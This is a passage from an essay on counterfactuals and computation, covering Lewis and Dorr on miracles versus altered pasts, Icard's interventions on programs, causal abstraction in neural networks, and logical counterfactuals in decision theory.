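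Halpern and Moses also give an example with an unreliable line, which is certain to deliver a message only if the sender sends it infinitely often. Under one protocol, the sender sends the bit in every round regardless of what happened before. Under another, it sends the bit in the first round, and in each later round only if it sent the bit in the previous one. The runs are again identical. Under the first protocol, missing one round would do no harm, because infinitely many messages would still follow. The instruction therefore tells the sender to skip the round, and the sender disobeys by sending the bit. Under the second, missing one round would mean never sending again, so every message is necessary and the sender obeys. They compare this to putting off the washing-up for another day, which is always safe unless skipping a day means never doing it.

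So two senders can behave identically even though only one follows its instructions. This makes it less strange that two worlds with the same history could run different computations. But Halpern and Moses know which protocol each sender uses because they wrote both, and someone who saw only the messages couldn't tell.

### Is the shortest program the right one?

A reasoner that can't tell several programs apart might prefer the shortest, but shortening a program can remove its counterfactual support. Since o never changes in the rule world, a programmer could simplify 1 − o to 1. This produces the constant world, which lacks NOT's row for an input of 1, much as Bishop's robot lost the branches it never used. Another simplification replaces the two lines u := 1 − o and m := u + o with m := 1. This preserves the whole transition rule for o and m and removes only u.

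Both changes are harmless if we only want the output. Solomonoff's weighting gives more weight to the changed programs, because a capacity that the history never uses still makes a program longer. With the made-up lengths from earlier, the constant world gets four times the weight of the rule world.

Whether this preference is principled depends partly on what laws of nature are. Chen describes two views. On the Humean view, the world fundamentally consists only of what happens in it, and the laws are the axioms of the summary that best balances simplicity, informativeness and a few other virtues. A Humean can accept the history reading and still have counterfactuals, because the history determines the best summary, which can serve as the transition rule. For the toy history, the best summary is presumably the constant world's rule. The rule world would then be a slightly worse description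 of the same world, and m would have stayed at 1 if o had been 1.

On the other view, which Chen calls minimal primitivism, laws are additional facts that constrain what happens, and simplicity is only a good guide to finding them. The world might follow the rule world's law, in which case someone who preferred the shortest program would be wrong about the counterfactuals and never find out.

On either view, a preference for simplicity helps choose between programs. As Chen notes, if laws could be arbitrarily complicated, it would be extremely easy to find deterministic laws for any world. The program in the list world, for example, can copy any finite history from a long enough list. Suppose some other part of the world switched o back and forth for a thousand steps. The list would need a thousand entries, while the instruction m := 1 − o would stay the same length. The constant world would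 give the wrong value of m the first time o was 1. In that case the shortest program would probably support NOT.

Preferring short programs therefore tends to preserve counterfactual support only where the history makes varied use of a rule. Emmy's neurons probably keep theirs. Even if one of them never receives a certain combination of signals, the laws that govern it also govern all the other neurons and everything else, so a short program for the whole world is unlikely to contain a special exception for that combination.

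But the answer still depends on the choice of universal machine. If another programming language swapped the lengths of the rule world and the constant world, the probability that m would become 0 after o = 1 would rise from about 20% to about 80%. For ordinary predictions, the choice of language usually matters less as data accumulates. Here the worlds agree on all the data, so more data never reduces the difference between languages. Keeping all three programs and their weights instead of picking the shortest wouldn't remove this dependence, because the weights also depend on the language.

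### If the state had been different

Even with a definite transition rule, it isn't obvious what else would have been different if o had been 1 at step 5. Because the rule always gives the same result from the same state, either the states at all earlier steps would have been different, or something would have broken the rule. Philosophers disagree about which to suppose.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, chooses to break the laws. Lewis's example is the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, where the button works perfectly and Nixon never presses it. On Lewis's account, this is true if some world in which Nixon presses the button and the holocaust follows is more similar to ours than any in which he presses it and no holocaust follows. The philosopher Kit Fine had objected that a world where the signal fizzles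 out is surely more like ours than one in ruins. In reply, Lewis compares four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button:

- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain in a tiny violation of our laws, a *miracle*. Everything before that matches our world exactly, and afterwards our laws hold and the missiles launch.
- There is no miracle, and the past is different all the way back.
- After the first tiny miracle, a second one stops the signal. Nixon's fingerprints, his memories and a slightly warm wire remain.
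- After the first tiny miracle, a vast and varied set of miracles removes every trace, and the future matches ours exactly.

To get the right answer, the first kind has to count as the most similar. Lewis therefore puts avoiding big, widespread miracles first, maximizing the region of exact match second, and avoiding small miracles third. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Lewis openly chose these priorities to fit judgements about counterfactuals. Laws still carry a lot of weight, but *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* points out that the closest worlds need not obey them perfectly.

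This only works if it is much harder to rejoin our history than to leave it. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's analysis doesn't give the intended result in many ordinary cases involving thermodynamically irreversible processes. Lewis accepts that it fails in a world consisting of a single atom, and the toy worlds are about that simple. Suppose a miracle changes o to 1 at step 5 in the rule world. If the rule holds from then on, m becomes 0 at step 6, and neither bit ever matches the actual history again. But a second miracle at step 6 could reset o to 0 and keep m at 1, restoring an exact match forever. It is hard to call a miracle that affects two bits widespread, so Lewis's priorities seem to favour the repaired world. In that world m is 1 right after o was 1, so by that standard even the rule world wouldn't compute NOT.

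When Dorr evaluates counterfactuals, he holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ. Lewis worried that this would make the past very different, since small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so a sufficiently similar initial state stays as close as we like to actual history for any finite time. The growth of small differences then supports his view, because pasts that look alike can lead to very different futures. On this view, if you had blinked just now, the distant past would have been different, but only in unimportant microscopic ways.

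Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. His opponent, Nancy, says the law has isolated exceptions. If a different present would have required a miracle, then giving Frank a glass of water would have made Nancy right and Frank's career a mistake. On that assumption, Frank could also be glad of any foolish thing he did, because otherwise the law would have been false.

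The same argument is hard to make against changing the past. It would need someone whose career depends on a claim about the early universe, and that claim would have to settle whether there would be a glass of water. Such a claim would have to specify an enormous number of particles to a preposterous number of decimal places, so nobody could even state it in physical terms. Dorr's preference for keeping the laws therefore relies on their being much simpler than the initial conditions. For a world where the initial conditions were much simpler than the laws, Dorr would keep the initial conditions and let the laws vary.

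This makes the list world awkward, because the program doesn't determine whether the list is part of the starting state or part of the law. If it is part of the starting state, the law is just "copy the next pair", and we should keep the law and change the list. If it is part of the law, the law is complicated and the start is simple, so we should keep the start and change the law. On a universal machine, one could even say that the machine provides the only law and that the whole program is part of the starting state. The choice doesn't matter for NOT. In either case, if o had been 1 at step 5, it would have been because the list had a 1 there, which gives us no reason to think that the next entry for m would have been different.

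### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to avoid the choice between Lewis and Dorr. The puzzle consists of four plausible claims about someone in a deterministic world where nothing breaks the laws:

1. If you had chosen differently, there would not have been a miracle.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same.
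3. If you had chosen differently, at least one thing that is actually true would not have been.
4. If two things would have been true in some case, then anything they jointly entail would have been true in that case too.

These claims can't all be true. The initial conditions and the absence of miracles together entail everything that actually happens. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that if you had chosen differently, everything would have been the same, including your choice. Lewis gives up the first claim and Dorr gives up the second.

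Gallow uses bets to show a problem with this. Suppose you are certain that there are no miracles. Bet A pays $10 if there are none and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if there are none and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take A. But under causal decision theory, you should choose the option that would bring about the best results, which on Lewis's view is B. If you take A, you get $10, but if you had taken B, a miracle would have occurred and you would have won $11. If you take B, you get $1, but you would have won nothing with A. Either way, B seems a dollar better. A similar bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr's view.

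Gallow gives up the fourth claim. On Gallow's theory, a counterfactual is true if a correct *causal model* supports it. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how some of them depend on others, and it is correct only if every combination of its variables' values is possible. A correct model can include your choice and whether there is a miracle, and in that model changing your choice wouldn't cause a miracle. Another correct model can include your choice and the initial conditions, and in that model changing your choice wouldn't affect the initial conditions. But no correct model can include all three, because a different choice with the same initial conditions and no miracle is impossible. We can therefore accept the first two claims but can't combine them.

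The theory's drawback is that it gives no answer in some cases. Gallow accepts that it doesn't settle whether, if you had chosen differently, there would have been either a miracle or different initial conditions. That is uncomfortable, because determinism seems to guarantee one or the other.

Gallow's approach suggests modeling the rule world with only o at one step and m at the next, and no variable for how o came to be 1. We still need a transition rule, because to check that the equation m := 1 − o is correct, we have to look at similar worlds in which o is 1 and see what m does there.

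### What the strong conditional needs

Chalmers's strong conditional avoids most of this dispute, because it concerns what a system does in a given state, *however it got there*. In the rule world, a miracle might set o to 1 at step 5, or o might have been 1 all along. At step 5, m is 1 after the miracle and 0 with the different past. But if the rule holds from then on, m is 0 at step 6 in both cases.

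Dorr mentions a recipe of this kind from Maudlin's later work, which changes the state at one moment as little as possible and then applies the laws. Dorr objects that many everyday counterfactuals also involve earlier history. For instance, if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it might have been the first time in months. This is a fair objection to the recipe as an account of ordinary speech, but it doesn't affect the strong conditional, which is only about what happens next.

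The strong conditional therefore needs the rule reading, or the text reading if the computation takes place in intermediate quantities like u. We must also decide what to assume about the rest of the state, since "o is 1" doesn't specify it. In the rule world, only o affects the next m. In the list world, if we allow any list, m becomes 0 after o = 1 with some lists and 1 with others. If we keep the list fixed, m always becomes 1. The strong conditional for NOT fails either way, as long as 0 stands for 0 and 1 for 1.

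From its actual start, the rule world enters only (0,0) and (0,1). It would have entered (1,0) if o had been 1 at the start. But no step can lead to (1,1), because every step leaves m equal to 1 − o. No lawful past leads to (1,1) at step 5, so Dorr's method can't produce it, though a miracle could.

States that never occur can show which parts of a system respond to which. Suppose a world has a third bit, n, and we allow only starting states in which n is 1 − o. At each step the program copies n into m and leaves o and n alone. After the first step, m is 1 − o in every history we allow, even though the program never reads o. To see that m depends on n and not on o, we need a state in which o and n are equal, and no such state ever occurs.

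Dorr discusses a real-world case with the same feature. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday while everyone in line for the presidency was there, the United States would have been left without a president. But with an ordinary lawful past, astronomers would have seen the comet coming and the city would have had time to evacuate. To work out what a comet does to an unwarned city, we must consider a state that ordinary lawful histories hardly ever produce. Dorr thinks the laws permit a past without a warning, but only with a series of very unlikely events, such as odd arrangements of air molecules that keep deflecting the comet's light away from the telescopes.

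The strong conditional should therefore cover every state to which the transition rule applies, including unreachable ones, apart from any exceptions Chalmers's "perhaps most" allows. But a program's author decides how widely its rule applies. Someone could write the toy history's rule as a table with two lines, (0,0) → (0,1) and (0,1) → (0,1). This is a complete deterministic program for that history, but it doesn't specify what happens when o = 1, so the rule reading then gives us no more than the history reading does.

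Chalmers, though, requires a physical state for every formal state. This program has none for an input of 1, so on his account it doesn't run NOT, and we don't have to treat the missing row as vacuously correct. That answer is at least definite, but it means whether a world runs Emmy can depend on whether someone wrote the world's rule more generally than its history required.

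## Interventions on the world program

We can find out what would happen at o = 1 by forcing o to be 1, running the world program and looking at m. This intervention avoids the dispute between Lewis and Dorr, because we don't have to work out how o came to be 1. But it requires the program's text, since we need to know what to override.

*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard) gives the example of an exam where every student is prepared, meaning that each student either brought a pencil or can get one because there are enough for everyone who needs one. Whether they would all have been prepared if there had been five more students depends on why there were enough pencils. If some mechanism guarantees as many pencils as students, they would have been. If there just happened to be enough, they might not have been. The exam room looks the same in both cases, just as the rule world and the constant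 world print the same bits.

### Holding a variable fixed

Icard treats a program as a Turing machine whose tape stores the values of a list of variables. The machine starts with some values, changes them as it runs, and halts. Its output is whatever values the variables have at that point. An intervention is a computable function that takes the code of one program and returns the code of another. It picks some variables and a value for each, and then changes the program in two ways:

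1. It adds instructions at the beginning that give the chosen variables their chosen values.
2. It adds a check before every original instruction. If the instruction would write to a chosen variable, the new program does everything else that the instruction does but leaves the value alone.

An intervention holds the chosen variables at their assigned values for the whole run, not just at the start. The rest of the program runs as before, including instructions that read those variables. If a program sets o to 0 at every step, a one-off change to o is overwritten immediately, but an intervention makes the change last.

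Icard also describes a race that shows how to combine an intervention with facts about what actually happened. A tortoise starts at position 1 and moves forward one place per step. A hare starts at 0, and at each step it has a one in four chance of jumping forward 1 to 7 places. Suppose the hare jumps one place at the first step and three at the third, which takes it to 4, level with the tortoise. Would it have caught up by then if it hadn't moved at the first step? Icard keeps the random choices from the actual race, holds the hare's position after the first step at 0, and runs the program again. The hare reaches only 3, so it wouldn't have caught up.

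Once we fix the random choices, the race is as deterministic as any world program. Lewis might call the change to the hare's position a miracle, but we don't have to rank it against other miracles, because it is just an edit to the program.

### Alf, Bea and Cam

Interventions on programs don't always behave like interventions in more familiar causal models. In Icard's main example, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each like to help if Alf were in trouble, unless the other is already helping. When they hear of trouble, each checks whether the other is already on the way and, if not, gets ready and goes without checking again. In Icard's program for this story, A means that Alf is in trouble, B and C mean that Bea and Cam, respectively, go to help, and D and E mean that they intend to. All five variables start at 0, and the program runs the four instructions in the table from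 top to bottom.

| Instruction | With A held at 1 | With A and B held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set D to 1 if Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't going | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| Set E to 1 if Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't going | E becomes 1 | E stays at 0 |
| Copy D into B | B becomes 1 | B stays at 1 |
| Copy E into C | C becomes 1 | C stays at 0 |

If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam wouldn't go. Each statement sounds right as a description of the neighbours, but together they break a law called *composition*. Under this law, if A would bring about both B and C, then A and B together would bring about C.

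Composition holds in *structural equation models*, the more usual way to represent causes. Such a model has an equation for each variable, and its predictions are the values that satisfy all the equations at once. If every solution with A = 1 also has B = 1 and C = 1, then also requiring B = 1 changes nothing. A program instead carries out its instructions in order, so setting B to 1 from the beginning changes the effect of the second instruction.

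The example depends on an ambiguity about when Bea is going to help. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, accept that separate variables for different times would remove the problem. If we held only Bea's final decision at 1, Cam would already have looked and would still go. But they think requiring times for everything is too strict, partly because people often use programs whose inner workings they don't understand. An image generator might produce blue skies and clouds when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. Ibeling and Icard prove that the logic of interventions on programs in general is strictly weaker than the logic of structural equations, and also weaker than that of approaches like Lewis's.

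A year later, *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) identified a class of programs for which composition does hold, meaning that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway doesn't change the others. This isn't true of programs in general. Programs in the class write each variable at most once, and their variables can be ordered in time so that each influences only later ones. They also give every variable a value under any computable intervention. Ibeling and Icard prove that this class matches the computable structural equation models exactly, in the sense that every computable intervention has the same effects in both.

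We can usually put a world program into this form by treating "o at step 4" and "o at step 5" as different variables, each set once from earlier variables. Composition then holds for the world program itself, but it may still fail when someone describes the same world with coarser variables, such as whether Bea goes to help.

### Direct causes

Icard defines X as a *direct cause* of Y if there are two interventions that hold every variable except Y fixed, differ only in the value they give to X, and make the program halt with different values of Y. In the program for Alf's neighbours, A is a direct cause of D and E but not of B or C, because Alf's trouble affects what the neighbours do only through what they intend. The direct causes also form a loop, from B to E to C to D and back to B.

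For programs in general, this relation is only *semi-decidable*, meaning that some method always finds a direct cause if there is one, but no method can always determine whether there is one. To search for a direct cause, we go through all possible pairs of interventions and run the resulting programs in turn, a few steps at a time, so that a program that never halts doesn't hold up the rest. We eventually find a pair that gives different values of Y if one exists, but otherwise we may search forever.

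Icard shows that no algorithm can always decide whether one variable in a program is a direct cause of another. For any program P, we can build a new one that runs P on the value of X and writes the result to Y. X is then a direct cause of Y exactly when P doesn't compute a constant function. So an algorithm that could always decide whether X is a direct cause of Y could also decide whether any given program computes a constant function, and a standard result shows that no algorithm can do that.

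In the 2018 paper, Ibeling and Icard prove a similar result about single interventions. No algorithm can always tell whether a program will halt with a given result after a given intervention. Deciding whether a finite set of such conditionals could all be true of *some* program is easier. That problem is NP-complete, so it is solvable, but no known algorithm is fast in every case.

These limits matter less for a single step of a world program. The transition rule gives a next state for every state, so each step finishes, and if the variables can take only finitely many values, we could in principle try them all. The limits matter more for questions about the long run, such as whether a thought Emmy had this morning ever affects what she writes. If it does, a long enough search will find the effect. But to rule out a world program because it runs nothing like her, Emmy needs to know that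 some dependence is absent, and she may never learn that from such a search.

### Intervening in the toy worlds

One step is enough for the toy worlds. The last row of the table shows the constant world rewritten as u := 1 − o and then m := u + o.

| World | m with o held at 0 | m with o held at 1 | Is o a direct cause of m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule world | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| List world | 1 | 1 | No |
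| Constant world | 1 | 1 | No |
| Constant world, rewritten with u | 1 | 1 | Yes, if u counts as a variable |

As before, only the rule world gives the value that NOT requires. In the list world, the intervention prevents the program from copying a 0 into o, but the program still copies the 1 for m from the list.

In the last row, changing o alone never changes m in the rewritten program, because u changes by the opposite amount. But Icard's definition holds *every* variable except m fixed, including u. With u held at 0, m is 0 when o is 0 and 1 when o is 1, so o is a direct cause of m. If we treat u as scratch work and don't count it as a variable, o is no longer a direct cause. Being a direct cause is therefore not enough for NOT, which requires the right values of m when we intervene on o alone.

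### Matching a detailed program to a simple one

The toy worlds have variables named o and m, so it is obvious where to intervene. A world program written in terms of particles has no variable for whether Emmy believes that it will rain, and any such variable would have to summarise many particles. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a few large-scale variables correctly summarise the causal behaviour of many small ones. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

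Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this theory to define what it is to implement a computation. They describe both the detailed system L and the simpler computation H as causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule that determines each variable's value. Run(L) stands for the values that L's variables end up with, and L_i is L after an intervention i. Two maps connect the models. One, τ, takes values of L's variables to values of H's variables. The other, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. The pair is an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

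τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The equation holds if intervening on the detailed system, running it and summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising the intervention and running the simple computation. Suppose H is the NOT function, L is one step of a toy world, and both maps leave everything as it is. If we set o to 1 in the constant world, the left side is o = 1 and m = 1, but the right side is o = 1 and m = 0, so the equation fails. In the rule world, both sides are o = 1 and m = 0, so it holds.

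Counterfactual support comes from requiring both maps to be "onto". Every intervention on H that we care about must then have a counterpart in L, even if nothing like it ever happens in L.

A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation with a restriction on τ. We sort L's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of H, though some variables may be left over. Each group has its own map, which gives the value of the corresponding variable of H. This resembles Chalmers's requirement that each component of a state have its own region.

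Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a circuit made of XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs agree and 0 otherwise. The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 agree, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 agree, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 agree. Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with this structure, which is to judge whether the objects in one pair are related in the same way as those in another. The answer is yes for two matching diamonds and two matching faces, or for two mismatched pairs, and no if only one pair matches.

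They then build a small neural network by hand that does the same job with 13 variables. One of its units computes x1 − x2, replacing negative results with 0, and another does the same for x2 − x1. These two units have equal values exactly when x1 = x2, so together they can serve as B1, using a map that checks whether their values are equal. Two other units serve as B2. Four later units correspond to nothing in the circuit.

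### Recoding the system first

Networks that learn from data tend to spread each piece of information over many units. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they couldn't find groups of units that matched the circuit. They did find a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of the original units' activations.

Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation*, which is any one-to-one recoding of a system's variables as new variables. They propose *abstraction under translation*, where a system implements a computation if some translation of the system, from a suitable class, has that computation as a constructive abstraction. Deciding which class is suitable is difficult, as they show with a second circuit.

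In this second circuit, D1 is 1 if A1 and A2 agree. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. The output is always the same as in the original circuit, but D1 doesn't affect anything else in the circuit, and no part of the circuit separately computes whether A3 and A4 agree.

To recode the second circuit, let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 agree and 0 otherwise. Since D2 is 1 when both pairs agree or both differ, comparing it with D1 recovers whether A3 and A4 agree. For example, if A1 and A2 differ but A3 and A4 agree, D1 and D2 are both 0, so B2 is 1. The recoding is one-to-one and turns the second circuit into the original one.

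To set B1 to 0 in the recoded circuit, we have to hold D1 at 0 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that gives 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. Geiger and colleagues count such replacements as interventions if they combine as ordinary interventions do, so that, for instance, changes to two different variables can be made in either order. But if we only hold D1 at 0, C does not change. B1 affects the output only because intervening on it also changes the rule for D2, which makes it hard to believe that the circuit was using B1 before the intervention.

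The same trick works on the constant world. It keeps o and replaces m with a new variable that is 1 when exactly one of o and m is 1. This recoding is one-to-one, because o and the new variable together determine m. Since m is always 1 after a step, the new variable is 1 when o is 0, and 0 when o is 1. If any translation is allowed, the constant world therefore runs NOT, even though the sensitivity to o comes entirely from the recoding.

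### Any algorithm with the right behaviour

We could forbid this particular trick by insisting that inputs and outputs keep their ordinary meanings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, do so, and prove that it isn't enough. If we can recode everything in between however we like, a suitable neural network implements every algorithm that has the same input-output behaviour. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

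- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, for each possible output, there are some activations that would make the network produce it.
- The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
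- The network gives the right output for every input.

The theorem covers only interventions that insert values the network could have produced itself, from some other input or after another intervention of this kind. Researchers normally use such interventions to test networks. Sutter and colleagues consider the theorem's assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that some networks violate them. They also prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, satisfy the assumption about different inputs with probability 1 if their weights are random and both weights and activations can be any real numbers.

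The proof works because a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information. Only countably many patterns of activation occur in a layer, so the recoding can give each new variable a value that identifies the whole pattern. Every variable then contains B1, B2 and anything else the algorithm might need. Chalmers worried about a similar loophole, in which every region of a system stores a copy of everything.

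When we intervene by taking one variable's value from one input and the rest from another, we usually get a combination that no input produces. The recoding matches each such combination to an unused pattern of activation from which the network happens to give the output that the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many patterns for each output and only countably many combinations, so there is always an unused pattern available.

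This proof shows that a recoding exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. They therefore also tried to learn such recodings from data. To test a recoding, they run a network on one input and replace the part of the recoded activations that supposedly stands for B1 with the same part from a run on another input. They then undo the recoding, run the rest of the network and check whether its output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The score is the percentage of swaps for which the two outputs match.

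One three-layer network had learned the same-or-different task almost perfectly. With linear recodings, which include rotations, its scores for the XNOR algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer. This might suggest that the network no longer kept B1 and B2 separate by that point. With a more flexible, non-linear recoding, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, the most complex recoding scored over 80% in the first layer.

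A harder test used a rule with six inputs. The answer is yes if the third and fourth inputs match and at least one of the other two pairs does too. One algorithm checks the third and fourth inputs once. A second combines that check with each of the other two pairs separately, then checks whether either combination holds. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the second algorithm in its middle layer. Linear recodings gave the second algorithm a perfect score there and the first about 75%. With non-linear recodings, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network to use the first algorithm instead, linear recodings gave the second about 65%, and non-linear recodings gave both perfect scores.

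These last results are hard to dismiss, because here we know which algorithm training put into the network. A test that gives both algorithms nearly the same score can't be detecting which one is there.

Sutter and colleagues also tested small Pythia language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. They looked for an algorithm that checks which of the two names is repeated and then outputs the other. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task, but non-linear recodings reached perfect scores on models of every size with random weights. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex recoding scored almost perfectly throughout training. Linear recodings came close to a perfect score only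 at the end.

Random models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, since they give wrong answers. The recoding seems to have learned the task itself and used the model mainly as a store of information about the sentence.

The method didn't always succeed. Another algorithm for the same-or-different task just remembers the first object, and no kind of recoding scored much better than 50% on it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear recoding on 1,280,000 examples, it never scored above 55%, even on those examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, it scored above 99% on them. They think the recoding wasn't flexible enough to fit the larger set. They found no two inputs with the same activations, so the activations did seem to contain the information.

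The method also failed on random language models when the test sentences used names that weren't in training. On the fully trained model, the non-linear recoding still scored perfectly with new names, and linear recodings did reasonably well.

### Control and explanation

Geiger and colleagues mostly accept this theorem. They describe the recodings as surprisingly hard to find in practice, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks of the kind Sutter and colleagues used couldn't learn them. That is true of the algorithm that remembers the first object, but misleading about the other experiments, where these networks usually did very well.

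Geiger and colleagues' main reply is that the strange recodings are still useful. Many philosophers think that we should be able to use a causal explanation to control a system and to work out what would happen if things were different. An abstraction under translation lets us do this for every what-if question about the algorithm. For example, if we want the second circuit to behave as though B1 were 0, we know exactly what to change. Geiger and colleagues therefore keep the permissive definition of implementation, with no limit on translations, but hold that some true claims of implementation explain little.

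They also think a good explanation has to help us predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child really works by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the right answers for arrows too. But if we found B2 only through a contrived recoding of the child's brain, we would have little reason to expect it to work for arrows. The experiment with new names supports this, because the recoding carried over to the new names in the trained model but failed in the random one.

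This is a sensible position for someone who studies brains or neural networks, but Emmy needs a yes-or-no answer. On the permissive definition, a suitable network runs her computation whenever it has the right outputs for all her possible inputs. This is far less trivial than Putnam's claim about rocks, because most things don't answer questions as she would, but it still means that what happens between input and output rarely helps her tell world programs apart. She could require that the mapping be explanatory, but which explanations are good depends partly on what someone wants to predict, and it would be odd if that settled whether she should discard a world program.

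### What someone has to choose first

Interventions give definite answers about o = 1 only once someone has chosen the variables. A version of the rule world could keep o and m in private memory, compute the next state there and then print a copy. Holding the printed o at 1 leaves the printed m at 1, because the program never reads its own output, whereas holding the stored o at 1 changes m to 0. Someone who had seen only the output wouldn't know that "o" could refer to two different variables.

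The method also assumes a particular program text. Whether o was a direct cause of m in the constant world depended on whether the text contained u. Interventions can't supply rows that the text leaves out. The two-line table for the toy history, for example, still has no entry to follow after we set o to 1. Larger edits, such as replacing a whole subprogram with a constant, also require someone to specify where the subprogram is.

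We also have to choose which mappings to allow. If we allow only linear ones, we rule out the recoding that made the constant world compute NOT, but we may also miss real computations. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly non-linear way. There is also no obvious reason for a world program's particles to encode Emmy's beliefs linearly.

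Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. This trade-off arises if we allow every mapping but penalise complicated ones, much as Hutter adds the length of the program that locates the observer to the length of the world program. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small models trained to read information out of a network, and never settled it.

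## Logical counterfactuals

Intervening on a world program is harmless if we only want to learn how the program works, but the edited program is a different hypothesis about the world. Suppose Emmy takes one program, with its starting state, to be the whole truth. Everything she does then follows from it by arithmetic, just as 56 follows from 7 × 8. If she wonders what would have happened had she acted differently, she is supposing that a calculation had a result it doesn't have.

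A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would be true if something logically impossible were the case. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) expresses it with a function f, which stands for the agent's decision process. On input x the function returns b, and the agent asks what would happen if f(x) were c, with f and x unchanged. Anyone can check that f(x) = b by running the program, so the supposition contradicts arithmetic, and no arrangement of matter could make it true.

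### What stays fixed

The rule world, which sets m to 1 − o and keeps o at 0, shows how this differs from changing a physical state or a program. Each supposition below would make m equal 0 after a step.

| Supposition | What we change | Calculation for m | Is the calculation correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o is 1 instead of 0 | The physical state | 1 − 1 = 0 | Yes |
| The instruction is m := o | The program | m copies o, which is 0 | Yes |
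| NOT returns 0 for an input of 0 | A mathematical fact | 1 − 0 = 0 | No |

Chalmers's strong conditional needs only a change of state, because NOT does return 0 for an input of 1. But if we hold the whole rule world fixed, including its starting state, then "o is 1 at step 5" is also a false claim about a program's output. Supposing that claim to be true is therefore a logical counterfactual too, though about the world program rather than NOT.

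The difference matters most when a world runs the same calculation in several places. Suppose two chips on different continents both compute NOT of 0. If we force one chip's output to 0, or rewrite its program, the other chip still outputs 1. But if NOT itself returned 0 for that input, both chips should output 0.

### Why decision theorists wanted them

To choose the best action, an agent needs some idea of what each action would lead to. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that this is awkward when the agent and its environment are both deterministic, because the agent will only take one action. The usual answer, from causal decision theory, is to intervene on the action, hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, and compare the results of each option.

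Soares and Fallenstein think causal decision theory goes wrong when an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Neither player's action causes the other's, so causal decision theory assigns the copy the same probability p of cooperating whichever action the agent considers. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so defecting looks better whatever p is. But the two players run the same program on the same input, so they must act the same way. If the program returned "cooperate", both would get 2, and if it returned "defect", both would get 1. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should cooperate and that we need to vary the algorithm's output everywhere it runs.

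Many decision theorists think defecting is rational even against a copy. Emmy has a use for logical counterfactuals whether or not they are right, because she would face the same difficulty if she were the only agent in the world. If she can work out what she will do, every alternative she considers contradicts something she can prove.

We could try to avoid this from the outside by changing the program so that it runs once with an agent that takes the $5 and once with an agent that takes the $10, then comparing what they get. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, agrees that this gives the right answers for a world that takes the agent's program as an input and responds only to its action. But the method wouldn't capture the reasoning of an agent that has to recognise copies of itself by deduction. It also needs a slot for the agent, which a program that describes particles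 doesn't have. Demski and Garrabrant add that somebody must already have divided a world with a slot into the agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the work.

### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Philosophers studied suppositions of this kind before decision theorists needed them, and call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses the same word for the suppositions an agent needs.

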